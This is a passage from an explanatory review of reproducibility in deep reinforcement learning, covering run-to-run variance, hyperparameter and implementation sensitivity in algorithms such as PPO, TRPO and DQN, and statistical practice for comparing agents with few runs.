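| Hopper, hop | 176 | 231 | 90 | 41 |
| Acrobot, swing up | 122 | 228 | 76 | 59 |
| Average | 405 | 594 | 181 | 82 |

Average returns rose on all five tasks, partly because fewer runs failed. The researchers had developed the changes on these tasks, so they also tried the same agent on 16 others. Over all 21 tasks, the average standard deviation fell by more than half. The agent did worse than the original on two of them, a running cheetah and a walking four-legged body, though nobody had adjusted its settings for those tasks.

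Much of the remaining variation came from sparse rewards. Four of the five tasks on which the combined agent still varied most had them, including the Finger and Reacher tasks in the table. DrQ-v2 trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating value. Bjorck and colleagues suspected that this made the estimates too low where rewards were rare. They instead used the average of the two estimates when training the value networks, kept the lower one for training the policy, and continued the extra image training throughout the run. With these changes, the average standard deviation over the 21 tasks was less than a third of the original.

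Irpan's theory therefore explains the Walker results poorly, though it may still be right about sparse rewards. Bjorck and colleagues showed that a lucky start mattered little, but their paired runs shared only the initial weights and the first random experience. A run can also get lucky later, when it first reaches a rare reward. That variation comes from exploration, and normalising the network cannot replace the experience that the unlucky runs lack.

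The study covered one agent on one family of tasks. Bjorck and colleagues did not rerun Irpan's Pendulum or the McGill experiments, so it is unclear whether saturated outputs explain those results. They also left open whether their fixes would help other algorithms.

### How much runs still vary

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took up that question with far more runs. They trained PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 seeds for each combination, and later added four other algorithms. They scored each run by its average return over all of training, so a run that learned late scored lower than one that learned early.

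Their measure of variation is the gap between the best and worst runs that remain after dropping the top 5% and the bottom 5%. They express it as a percentage of the range of possible scores, or of observed scores where the limits are unknown. On a task scored from 0 to 1,000, a value of 30% means a gap of 300 points.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21 control tasks | 29% |
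| SAC | 21 control tasks | 20% |
| TD-MPC2 | 21 control tasks | 18% |
| TD-MPC | 21 control tasks | 12% |
| DQN | 5 Atari games | 17% |
| Rainbow | 5 Atari games | 14% |

For supervised learning, Tanaka and Mahmood trained networks to recognise digits, classify photographs and detect objects, again with 100 seeds each. The largest gap was 5%, and no run failed. These samples, which neither Irpan nor Karpathy had, support their impression that reinforcement learning is much less predictable than supervised learning.

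TD-MPC's results varied least. It learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. It needed only 500,000 steps of experience, compared with PPO's 10 million. But this comparison covers only the 21 control tasks, out of 48, on which every algorithm learned something in its better runs. On 17 of the 48, even TD-MPC's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000, so low variation there would only mean that the agent reliably failed. TD-MPC2, a later version designed to be more robust, scored slightly higher on average but varied more.

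PPO failed in 30% of its runs on one task, swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there. The match with Irpan's failure rate, on what sounds like the same task, is probably a coincidence. His version rewarded every movement towards the vertical, whereas the 2026 version has a sparse reward. PPO's failures in the 2026 version could come from runs that seldom reached the upright position, but that can hardly explain Irpan's failures.

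The pendulum also shows how an ordinary chart can hide failed runs. Suppose 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367, so a band of one standard deviation around the mean runs from 193 to 927 and leaves out all the failures. A band of one standard error, which researchers also use, runs from 523 to 597 and contains no runs. This problem is widespread, because about two thirds of the score distributions for PPO and SAC differed significantly from a bell curve, and some had two peaks. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend drawing every run and highlighting the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

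They also tried Bjorck and colleagues' normalisation on both PPO and SAC, alone and together with layer normalisation, a related method that rescales the values inside each layer. PPO's results became more consistent or better overall. SAC's variation mostly stayed the same or increased, even though SAC is closer than PPO to the agent the normalisation was designed for. All the runs used the algorithms' default settings, so other settings might have helped SAC. Still, saturated outputs are not the only reason identical runs diverge.

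Two agents can be easy to compare even when their results vary between runs. Rainbow varied about as much as DQN, the older Atari agent it builds on. But averaged over the five games, Rainbow's 5th-percentile score was 49% of the range, while DQN's 95th-percentile score was 28%. A researcher would have needed very few runs to see that Rainbow was better.

These figures are for algorithms published between 2015 and 2024, and each agent learned in a single copy of its environment. Researchers often train an agent in many copies at once, and the study does not show how much results vary with that setup.

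### Fixed data and language models

If runs diverge because agents influence their own data, runs that learn from a fixed dataset should agree better. Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) provide some evidence in *Beyond Success Rates*. They trained four algorithms to reach goals using only recorded behaviour, with 64 combinations of settings and five seeds for each. The tasks included guiding a four-legged body through a maze and moving a cube with a robot arm. Averaged over settings and algorithms, the variance in success rate between seeds was between 0.0025 and 0.0043, depending on the task, which is a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 percentage points.

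This result is modest and fits the idea, but the study's design makes the runs look more alike than they otherwise would. Töpperwien and colleagues divided training into four phases. At the start of each phase after the first, every run restarted from one shared checkpoint, a saved copy of a good network, which erased any earlier differences between seeds. The average also includes many settings that almost always failed and so had little room to vary. For two of the algorithms, the more successful settings often varied more.

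Language models are now a major use of reinforcement learning, and in one recent test repeated runs gave similar results. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to carry out machine-learning projects, such as repairing a program that predicts house prices. They compared a reward based only on whether the final result was successful with one that also scored each tool use. With three seeds each, success rates on tasks similar to those in training were 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% for the first reward, and 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8% for the second. The standard deviations were 1.0 and 0.6 points, much smaller than the 21-point difference in average success rate.

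The likely reason is that the model had already trained on demonstrations and completed 44% of these test tasks before any reinforcement learning. At that success rate, no run depends on a lucky first success.

Six runs are still few. If 30% of runs failed, as on Irpan's Pendulum, all six would succeed about 12% of the time. Standard deviations estimated from three runs are also unreliable, and the true values could be several times larger. All six runs started from the same checkpoint, so the figures don't include any differences that would have arisen while the model was learning from demonstrations.

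## Hyperparameters and undocumented code

A new random seed is about the smallest change anyone can make to a run. Irpan compared sensitivity to the seed to a canary in a coal mine, reasoning that if chance alone could change the results so much, a real difference in the code could change them far more. Researchers ran into such differences when they rebuilt published algorithms, changed the size of a network, or switched to another version of the same program.

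### Months of debugging

Debugging took up much of the six weeks Irpan spent on NAF and the eight months of Rahtz's project. According to *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, events outside the project caused part of Rahtz's five-month overrun, but one mistake took a couple of months to find.

Rahtz's system fed the game's images to two networks, the policy and the reward model. Networks usually train better when their inputs are normalised, or rescaled to a standard range. Rahtz had normalised the images for the policy but forgotten to do so for the reward model. Agents failed to learn, yet the reward model predicted the choices between clips accurately, so Rahtz had no reason to suspect it. Rahtz then happened to notice that training worked much better when the input was the difference between successive frames, and could not see why that should matter in such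 a simple environment. Subtracting one frame from the next sets the background to zero, which hinted at a problem with normalisation.

Near the end of the project, Rahtz found another mistake. The reward model passed the two clips through two copies of the same network, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, switched off different units in each copy. Fixing this "completely broke training", although the model's predictions looked as accurate as before. The other settings may have come to depend on the mistake, but Rahtz did not establish the cause.

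Some of the missing details were in the code but not in the papers. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) found several when they rebuilt DQN, DeepMind's Atari agent, for *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*. During training, DeepMind's code ended an episode whenever the player lost a life, instead of waiting for the end of the game. Almost all rewards in Atari games are positive, so this taught the agent to avoid losing a life no matter what. In Seaquest, a submarine game, agents trained without this rule did much worse throughout training. In Breakout they caught up about halfway through, but their scores varied more.

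The DQN paper's pseudocode also seems to update the network at every step, but the code updated it every fourth step. The paper cited the standard RMSProp optimiser, but the code used a variant. Roderick and colleagues used the standard version and had to cut the learning rate from the published 0.00025 to 0.00005. Their agent then scored higher than DeepMind's on Pong (19.7 to 18.9) and Seaquest (6,309 to 5,286), but lower on Breakout (339 to 401). The published result was therefore real, but a reader with only the paper would have had trouble reproducing it.

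### A larger network

Henderson and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by changing one setting at a time and leaving the rest at their defaults. They averaged each result over five seeds. The default policy network had two layers of 64 units, and they also tried layers of 400 and 300 because other papers had used them.

| Algorithm | Task | Layers of 64 and 64 | Layers of 400 and 300 |
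|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Hopper | 2,790 | 61 |
| PPO | HalfCheetah | 2,201 | −1,180 |
| TRPO (original code) | Hopper | 2,674 | 2,980 |
| TRPO (original code) | HalfCheetah | 1,939 | 1,791 |
| DDPG (OpenAI's code) | Hopper | 1,632 | 1,419 |
| DDPG (OpenAI's code) | HalfCheetah | 4,198 | 5,579 |

The larger network ruined PPO's performance, made little difference to TRPO and helped DDPG on HalfCheetah. A footnote suggests why PPO failed. Each PPO update changed the policy about 33.5 times as much with the larger network, as measured by KL divergence. The learning rate sets how far each weight moves, and when many more weights move, their combined effect on the action is larger. PPO's limit on policy changes evidently did not prevent these larger changes.

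Henderson and colleagues note that a large network may need a different learning rate or limit. Their result shows the effect of changing only the network, and a large network with its own settings might have done well.

Activation functions, which transform the output of each unit in a network, also affected results. Replacing tanh with ReLU, another common choice, in the policy network raised PPO's return on HalfCheetah from 2,201 to 2,971, while the same replacement in the value network lowered it to 1,288.

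Even the two McGill papers gave different advice about network size. Islam and colleagues found that hidden layers of 400 and 300 units clearly beat smaller ones for TRPO on HalfCheetah, while the later paper found no benefit. The earlier experiments used ReLU and the later ones tanh, and the runs differed in length. The best network for TRPO on HalfCheetah therefore seems to depend on settings that a reader might not think to check.

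### Three programs called TRPO

Researchers usually compare a new algorithm with an established one, often taken from a public codebase. Henderson and colleagues ran three versions of TRPO with the small network: the original code, the version in the rllab library, and the one in OpenAI's Baselines.

| TRPO code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
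| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

The Baselines version of TRPO did best on Hopper and worst on HalfCheetah, so no version was best on both. If a new algorithm scored 1,000 on HalfCheetah, its inventor could truthfully report that it did about five times as well as TRPO or only half as well, depending on which implementation they compared it with. DDPG results also varied by codebase, with three implementations scoring 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573 on HalfCheetah.

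The largest of these gaps, 1,734 points between the original TRPO and the Baselines version, is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about six times the standard error of the difference. But the settings were less equal than the main text of the paper suggests. According to its supplement, the rllab version estimated values with a linear function because it offered no neural network for this. In the direct comparison of the three programs, the original code and rllab also collected 20,000 steps for each update, while the listed default was 5,000. These differences may account for part of the apparent effect of the code. The warning about comparisons still applies, though, because a researcher who downloaded rllab would also have got the linear function.

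### Multiplying the reward

Some researchers multiplied all rewards by a constant such as 0.1 before training DDPG. Scaling rewards by a positive constant cannot change which policy is best. For example, if one policy earns 50 and another earns 40, multiplying by 0.1 changes their rewards to 5 and 4.

Multiplying the rewards by a constant can still change training, because a network has to learn the numbers themselves. If a HalfCheetah earns 5 per step, with the discount factor of 0.995 that Henderson and colleagues used, the value of a typical state is about 5 / (1 − 0.995) = 1,000. A new value network starts with outputs near 0, so its early errors and the gradients that correct them are very large. Multiplying the rewards by 0.1 lowers the target to 100. If the constant is too small, however, the differences between good and bad actions become too small to distinguish from the network's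 ordinary errors. The constant also multiplies the policy gradient, which in the simplest algorithms has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG failed to learn HalfCheetah when they multiplied rewards by less than 0.01. Multipliers of 1 or 10 often worked well, but the best choice varied between tasks. It also changed when they added layer normalisation, which they took as a sign that the effect of reward scale comes from training deep networks with gradients.

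Two earlier papers had recommended multiplying rewards by 0.1. Islam and colleagues tested this and found no benefit, even with the DDPG code from one of those papers. On HalfCheetah, unscaled rewards gave much higher returns.

### The parts of PPO that its paper left out

By 2018, PPO had a reputation for outperforming TRPO, and most people credited PPO's clipping rule. Engstrom, Ilyas and their coauthors at MIT and the investment firm Two Sigma examined whether the rule was responsible.

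The rule applies to ρ, the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Take an action with an advantage of 2 and the usual ε of 0.2. At a ratio of 1.1 the objective is 2.2, and making the action more probable raises it further. At 1.3 the two terms are 2.6 and 2.4, so the minimum is 2.4. It stays at 2.4 however much the ratio grows, and the action no longer contributes to the gradient.

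The rule's weakness is that it acts only after the policy has moved too far. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) that every ratio equals 1 at the start of a round of updates, so the first step is the same as it would be without clipping. Its size depends on the learning rate and the shape of the objective. Once a ratio has left the range, clipping removes the incentive to push it further but does not pull it back. When they trained PPO on a simulated humanoid, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit. They suspect that this makes PPO sensitive to the learning rate, which would fit the large network's failure on Hopper.

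"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" compared OpenAI's PPO code with the PPO paper and listed nine changes, which it called code-level optimisations, that the PPO paper barely described or did not mention.

| Optimisation | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Applies a limit like PPO's own to changes in the value estimates |
| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards |
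| Initialisation | Starts from orthogonal weight matrices, scaled differently in each layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate during training, on some tasks |
| Reward clipping | Cuts off rewards outside a range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10 |
| Observation normalisation | Rescales observations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 |
| Observation clipping | Cuts off observations outside a range, usually −10 to 10 |
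| Tanh activations | Uses tanh between the layers of both networks |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds 0.5 |

Most of these details look minor, but some change the problem the agent is solving. Clipping rewards, unlike multiplying them by a positive constant, can change which policy is best. If one action earns 10 and another earns 50, an agent whose rewards are clipped at 10 has no reason to prefer the second.

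Engstrom and colleagues could test only the first four in every combination. They trained PPO on Walker2d (the two-legged Walker) and Humanoid with each of the 16 combinations, choosing the best learning rate for each and running five random seeds. Reward scaling, annealing and initialisation all had a clear effect, and PPO needed them to reach its highest scores.

### Who deserved the credit

In their main experiment, Engstrom and colleagues separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the optimisations. They ran PPO without the optimisations, TRPO with similar ones, and PPO with the optimisations but without clipping. Each average comes from at least 80 agents, compared with five in the McGill experiments.

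| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard code | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the optimisations | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with optimisations | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Walker2d, standard PPO, which includes the optimisations, beat TRPO without them by 501 points. When PPO also lacked them, it scored 56 points less than TRPO. On Hopper, PPO's lead shrank from 470 points to 99 when neither algorithm had the optimisations and to 47 when both did. Most of standard PPO's lead therefore came from the optimisations.

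The paper slightly overstates its case in concluding that the choice of algorithm had no significant effect once the optimisations were equal. TRPO with optimisations beat standard PPO by 224 points on Humanoid and lost to it by 242 on Walker2d, and in both cases the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The choice of algorithm did matter, but neither algorithm was consistently better. The comparison also favoured TRPO, because the researchers searched for its best combination of optimisations, while PPO kept the combination in OpenAI's code.

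PPO without clipping matched standard PPO on Humanoid, came close on Hopper and did clearly worse on Walker2d. This seems to contradict the PPO paper, in which removing the limit on policy changes was disastrous on HalfCheetah. Learning rates probably explain much of the difference. In the search by Engstrom and colleagues, the version without clipping ended up with a policy learning rate 5 to 7.5 times lower than standard PPO's. A policy that takes small enough steps has less need for a limit on large ones, so clipping may be most useful for letting PPO take larger steps safely.

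A much larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, found more support for PPO. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) at Google implemented more than 50 design choices in a single program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated bodies. With the rest of the code held equal, PPO's objective did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. The plain policy gradient did worse than PPO's objective on all five, even though the researchers also searched over its learning rate.

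These results are compatible. The Google study compared PPO with several other objectives but not with TRPO, which also limits how far the policy moves. The version of PPO without clipping still multiplied each advantage by the ratio ρ, which partly corrects for data collected by an older policy. The plain policy gradient has no such correction, so it performs worse when an algorithm reuses a batch. Some protection against stale data therefore seems to help, but PPO's particular form of it got too much credit.

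### What a catalogue can and cannot settle

Andrychowicz and colleagues wanted to turn the undocumented choices into a list of recommendations. When they sampled all the choices at random, agents hardly learned, because a single bad value often prevented learning. They therefore started from a configuration that worked and varied related choices together, such as those that determine the shape of the networks.

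*What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* recommends making the weights in the policy's last layer 100 times smaller, so that the first actions stay close to zero whatever the agent observes. The study describes the effect of these first actions as its most surprising result. On Humanoid, smaller weights in this layer improved performance by 66%, yet papers rarely mentioned how they initialised the policy. Irpan's Reacher policy, by contrast, started with extreme actions, which left the arm spinning at full force.

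Other findings were harder to turn into advice. Normalising the value estimates was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d, and the researchers were not sure why. Value clipping, one of the nine extras in OpenAI's code, made results worse at every threshold they tried. Tanh was the best activation function and ReLU the worst, whereas Henderson and colleagues had usually found ReLU or a variant of it best. With a catalogue like this, engineers don't have to discover for themselves that a choice exists, but they can't always use it to decide, because the best option depends on the task and the other settings.

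### Libraries that disagree

Someone starting a project in 2026 rarely needs to write PPO from scratch, because public libraries such as Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL provide working, widely used versions. Their users are much less likely to lose two months to a missing line in the algorithm, though Rahtz's mistake was in the reward model, which a standard library might not have covered.

PPO still differs from one library to another, however. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested the PPO implementations in OpenAI's Baselines and four of the most popular maintained libraries, including Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, on 56 Atari games. Three of the five implementations beat the human reference score in 50% of their runs, while the other two did so in less than 15%. Even the three better ones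 differed significantly from each other on nine games. The researchers read the source code and traced the gaps mainly to differences in how the libraries implemented the algorithm.

In a pilot study, Hundal and colleagues ran DQN in Stable-Baselines3 and in Dopamine, a Google library, with the same hyperparameters and got clearly different learning curves. The differences between the two programs can look small. An Atari agent sees the last few frames together, but at the start of a game there are no earlier frames. Stable-Baselines3 fills the gap with copies of the first frame, while Dopamine fills it with zeros. DQN also begins by choosing many actions at random and gradually chooses fewer. Stable-Baselines3 starts reducing the share of random actions immediately, while Dopamine waits until much later. Hundal and colleagues thought this timing could explain why one curve rose more steeply,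 but they did not test it separately.

They then repeated a published comparison with a different implementation of DDPG, and two of the three conclusions they checked reversed. They also found 23 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, that treated implementations as interchangeable. The repeated comparison shows that the problem Henderson and colleagues found in three versions of TRPO persisted after better-maintained software became available, but one such study cannot show how many of the 23 papers are wrong.

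### One setting for many tasks

A more ambitious solution is an agent that doesn't need to be tuned for each task. Before the complaints, DQN had already used the same network design and hyperparameters for all its Atari games. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, extends this approach to a much more varied set of tasks. It learns a model of its environment and rescales rewards, observations and advantages so that the same hyperparameters can work even when those values differ widely in scale.

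For the user, a fixed setting that works removes the whole search. It does not follow that each ingredient makes an algorithm easier to adjust. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by adding six kinds of normalisation to PPO one at a time, including several from DreamerV3. They defined sensitivity as

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\Gamma(e,h)$$

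where $E$ is the set of tasks and $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the score on task $e$ with setting $h$, rescaled so that tasks are comparable. The left-hand term is the average score when every task gets its own best setting, and the right-hand term is the average for the best single setting. Suppose setting A scores 1.0 on one task and 0.2 on another, B scores 0.3 and 0.9, and C scores 0.7 on both. Adjusting for each task gives an average of 0.95, while the best compromise, C, gives 0.7, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

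Adkins and colleagues tried five values for each of four hyperparameters and ran all 625 combinations 200 times on each of five simulated bodies. They did this for PPO and six variants of it, for a total of over 4.3 million runs. No variant both raised the best performance and lowered sensitivity to hyperparameters. All three ways of normalising advantages raised performance but also made PPO more sensitive. For the two from the DreamerV3 research, sensitivity rose by more than performance did.

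This is strong evidence about PPO on those five tasks, but weaker evidence about DreamerV3, which combines its techniques in a very different agent. The tasks were also fairly similar. One of DreamerV3's techniques compresses large values, and the researchers acknowledge that their rewards may not have varied enough in size for it to help. The similarity also makes it more worrying that PPO lost a significant part of its performance when it had to use one setting for all five tasks, since each involved a body learning to move.

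Newer algorithms also have more hyperparameters. Adkins and colleagues counted 16 in DQN, 25 in Rainbow and 34 in Agent57, a later Atari agent, excluding those that define the network's shape. Many can be left at their defaults. Tuning only three of the study's four settings brought some PPO variants close to their best performance, but a user with a new task has to find out which three to tune.

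Cybersecurity researchers now face this problem with tasks that have no established settings. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained PPO to defend a simulated company network against an intruder. Starting from the default settings in Stable-Baselines3, they changed the learning rate, discount factor or clipping limit one at a time and trained 20 agents for each version. After 2.5 million steps, the results differed drastically. The agents with an altered learning rate or discount factor were still improving when training stopped, so some of the difference may have been in how fast they learned. Unlike the learning rate, the discount factor also changes the objective, as it did for Swimmer.

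McFadden and colleagues also reviewed 66 papers that applied deep RL to cybersecurity between 2018 and 2025. Only 21 reported all their hyperparameters, 24 reported some and 21 reported none. Without the code, anyone rebuilding an agent from a paper that reported none would have to guess the learning rate.

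## How many runs a fair comparison needs

Two teams can use identical code and settings and still publish different results. Suppose an algorithm works in 70% of its runs, as Irpan's did on Pendulum, and each team trains five agents. Each team has a 17% chance that all five succeed and a 47% chance that three or fewer do. The two teams will report different success counts about 73% of the time.

Rankings are unreliable for the same reason. Suppose a rival algorithm works in 90% of its runs, and a researcher trains five agents with each. The worse algorithm has more successes in 10% of such comparisons and ties in 24%, so the better one fails to come out ahead about a third of the time.

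### Five runs or fewer

Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs behind the results in seven well-known papers. Three papers used five runs, one used three, and the PPO paper used three to nine. Of the other two, one reported only its top five runs and the other only its top two or three.

Selecting the best runs can make a poor algorithm look excellent. If an algorithm works in only 30% of its runs, a researcher who trains five agents has a 47% chance of getting at least two successes, in which case a chart of the top two would show no failures.

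Some papers also reported the highest average return an agent reached at any point in training, so a policy that improved and then collapsed kept its best score. When Henderson and colleagues ran the rllab version of TRPO on HalfCheetah, its average return was 3,576 and its maximum was 5,197. A reader who compared one paper's maximum with another's average could easily mistake the difference for progress.

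### Intervals, power and significance

Henderson and colleagues proposed three statistical tools. The first was the bootstrap, which estimates how much an average might change with new runs. A program draws five scores at random from the five measured ones, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times and uses the spread of the averages to calculate a 95% confidence interval.

DDPG averaged 5,037 on HalfCheetah, with an interval from 3,664 to 6,574. The next best algorithm, ACKTR, averaged 3,888, with an interval from 2,288 to 5,131. The intervals overlapped widely, and a t-test gave p = 0.10. Five runs were too few to establish which of the two was better, though they were enough to show that DDPG outperformed TRPO, whose interval ended at 1,464.

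Significance tests, the second tool, sometimes gave a different result from the bootstrap. In the comparison of DDPG with PPO on the same task, the t-test gave p = 0.029, which usually counts as significant, but the bootstrap interval for the difference included zero.

The third tool, power analysis, estimates how likely an experiment is to detect a real difference of a given size. Henderson and colleagues raised all of an algorithm's scores by 25% and simulated many experiments to see how often the increase was statistically significant. Five runs were enough for TRPO on Hopper, but for less stable combinations of algorithm and environment, the increase tended not to be significant. Henderson and colleagues did not recommend a fixed number of runs.

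Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, showed how to choose the number of runs. As a warning, they began by comparing a DDPG program with itself on HalfCheetah, treating two sets of five runs as if they came from different algorithms. Welch's t-test, which allows one algorithm to vary more than the other, gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564. Both results pointed to a difference that did not exist.

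To measure how often this happens, Colas and colleagues also took 42 runs of a single algorithm and repeatedly compared random groups of them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate, while Welch's test gave one slightly more than 5% of the time. They preferred Welch's test and advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

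Small experiments also miss real differences. Colas and colleagues compared DDPG agents that explored by adding noise to their actions with agents that added it to their network's weights. With five runs each, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, and the difference was not significant. If the true gap was 1,382 points, as these averages suggest, the chance of missing it was 51% with five runs each and 19% with ten. With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

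Calculating how many runs a comparison needs requires an estimate of how much results vary between runs, and an estimate from five runs can be badly wrong. In one example from Colas and colleagues, an unlucky estimate would lead a researcher to plan seven runs when the experiment needed 17. They recommend at least 20 runs for the pilot study that produces the estimate, which is more than most papers of the time used for their final results.

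### One trained agent, many scores

Even the score of a single run is uncertain, because a trained agent doesn't play equally well every time. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on five Atari games. Each agent then played 100 games without further learning.

The PPO agents' scores on Breakout covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. The usual summary, a mean of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, makes them look far more consistent, because the standard error shows how precisely 1,000 games estimate the average, not how much scores vary from game to game. On Q\*bert, the scores of another algorithm, A2C, formed two clusters. Their mean, 2,425, fell between the clusters, so the agents rarely got that score.

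When someone has to choose one agent to use, picking the one with the highest single score favours erratic agents, because their scores are more extreme. Clary and colleagues suggest testing the chosen agent again on new games, which takes far less computation than training another one.

### A hundred runs of each Atari agent

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues carried out the largest check of published rankings, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They studied Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an agent has only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, to learn each of 26 games. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Researchers usually averaged three or five runs per game, then compared algorithms by the median of those averages across the 26 games.

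Agarwal and colleagues trained five published agents (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on every game. Including a variant of DrQ and extra runs of DER, they did 18,200 runs, which took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time. They then drew small samples from each set of 100 runs to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported.

The medians varied so much that the published ones were often far too high or too low. OTR had appeared to beat DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER might be better. Small samples also shifted the median in a consistent direction, because noise changes which games end up in the middle. The expected median for SPR differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's lead over the DrQ variant. Researchers would have needed about 50 to 100 runs per game to measure these medians well.

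Two other results changed because the original papers had scored their own agents more generously than rival agents. CURL's paper evaluated the agent ten times during training and reported the maximum. The best of ten independent evaluations of equally good agents is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so this procedure raises a score even if the agent never improves. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result. The evidence strongly favoured DER when both agents were scored by the same rules.

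The scores reported for another agent, SUNRISE, came from trying eight combinations of settings and keeping the best one for each game. Agarwal and colleagues did the same with DER, but varied only a dummy setting that had no effect on the agent. Choosing the best of its eight values for each game reproduced much of SUNRISE's advantage over DER.

Other benchmarks had similar problems. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses simulated bodies, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had reportedly improved on. On Procgen, a set of 16 tasks, the method UCB-DrAC had reportedly beaten PLR, but it had only a 40–50% chance of outscoring PLR on a randomly chosen task.

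Five to 15 runs were also too few to show that SPR's lead over DER was statistically significant, but more runs confirmed that it was real. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of differences that fits the data, rather than simply whether the difference is significant.

### Better averages from few runs

Hardly any laboratory can afford 100 runs per game, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for a summary that varies less than the median. They recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With $M$ games, $N$ runs per game and the scores sorted as $x_{(1)} \le x_{(2)} \le \dots$, it is

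$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{MN}\sum_{i=MN/4+1}^{3MN/4} x_{(i)}$$

when $MN$ is divisible by four. For example, take the scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.5 and 10. The mean is 1.7, higher than all but one of the scores. The interquartile mean is 0.5, the average of the middle four.

On Atari 100k, ten runs per game give 260 scores, and the interquartile mean averages the middle 130. The median over games uses only the scores from the middle two games, so an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. Averaging more scores cancels more of the noise. For SPR, the expected median changed by 0.05 between three runs and 100, while the expected interquartile mean changed by 0.006.

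A stratified bootstrap then gives the confidence interval. For each game, a program draws $N$ scores with replacement from that game's $N$ runs. It then calculates the interquartile mean of the scores drawn across all games. The program repeats both steps 50,000 times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Three runs give little information about how much scores vary on one game, but errors in individual games partly cancel when the scores for all 26 are combined. In tests with DER, confidence intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs to contain the true value about as often as they should. Stratified intervals for the whole benchmark needed only five to ten runs, but with three they were too narrow.

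Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, are less optimistic about small experiments. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks, then sampled from these results. Weighting every task equally, they concluded that bootstrap intervals could not be trusted with fewer than 100 runs per task, and that telling similar algorithms apart could take hundreds or thousands. Their standard was stricter because they used the ordinary mean and required the intervals for all the algorithms to be right at once, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Still, ten runs may not be enough on other benchmarks.

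### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Atari researchers have largely adopted scores that combine results from many games and seeds, according to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025). But to save compute, they often test on only some of the games, and which games they choose can dramatically change how algorithms rank.

The number of runs still varies widely. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained every variant of its method with the same 50 seeds and compared the variants seed by seed. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to invent training algorithms, used three seeds on several tasks but ten on MountainCar, where a run either scores about −130 or fails with exactly −200. One invented algorithm had averaged −178.6 over three runs but averaged −144.9 over ten, with two failures in each case.

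Researchers repeat training runs less often with language models, where each run can be very expensive. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) examined 42 papers on how to assign credit to a language model's individual steps. Only ten reported repeated training runs, including one of the 15 on reasoning.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, uses the standard formula for the number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

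$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

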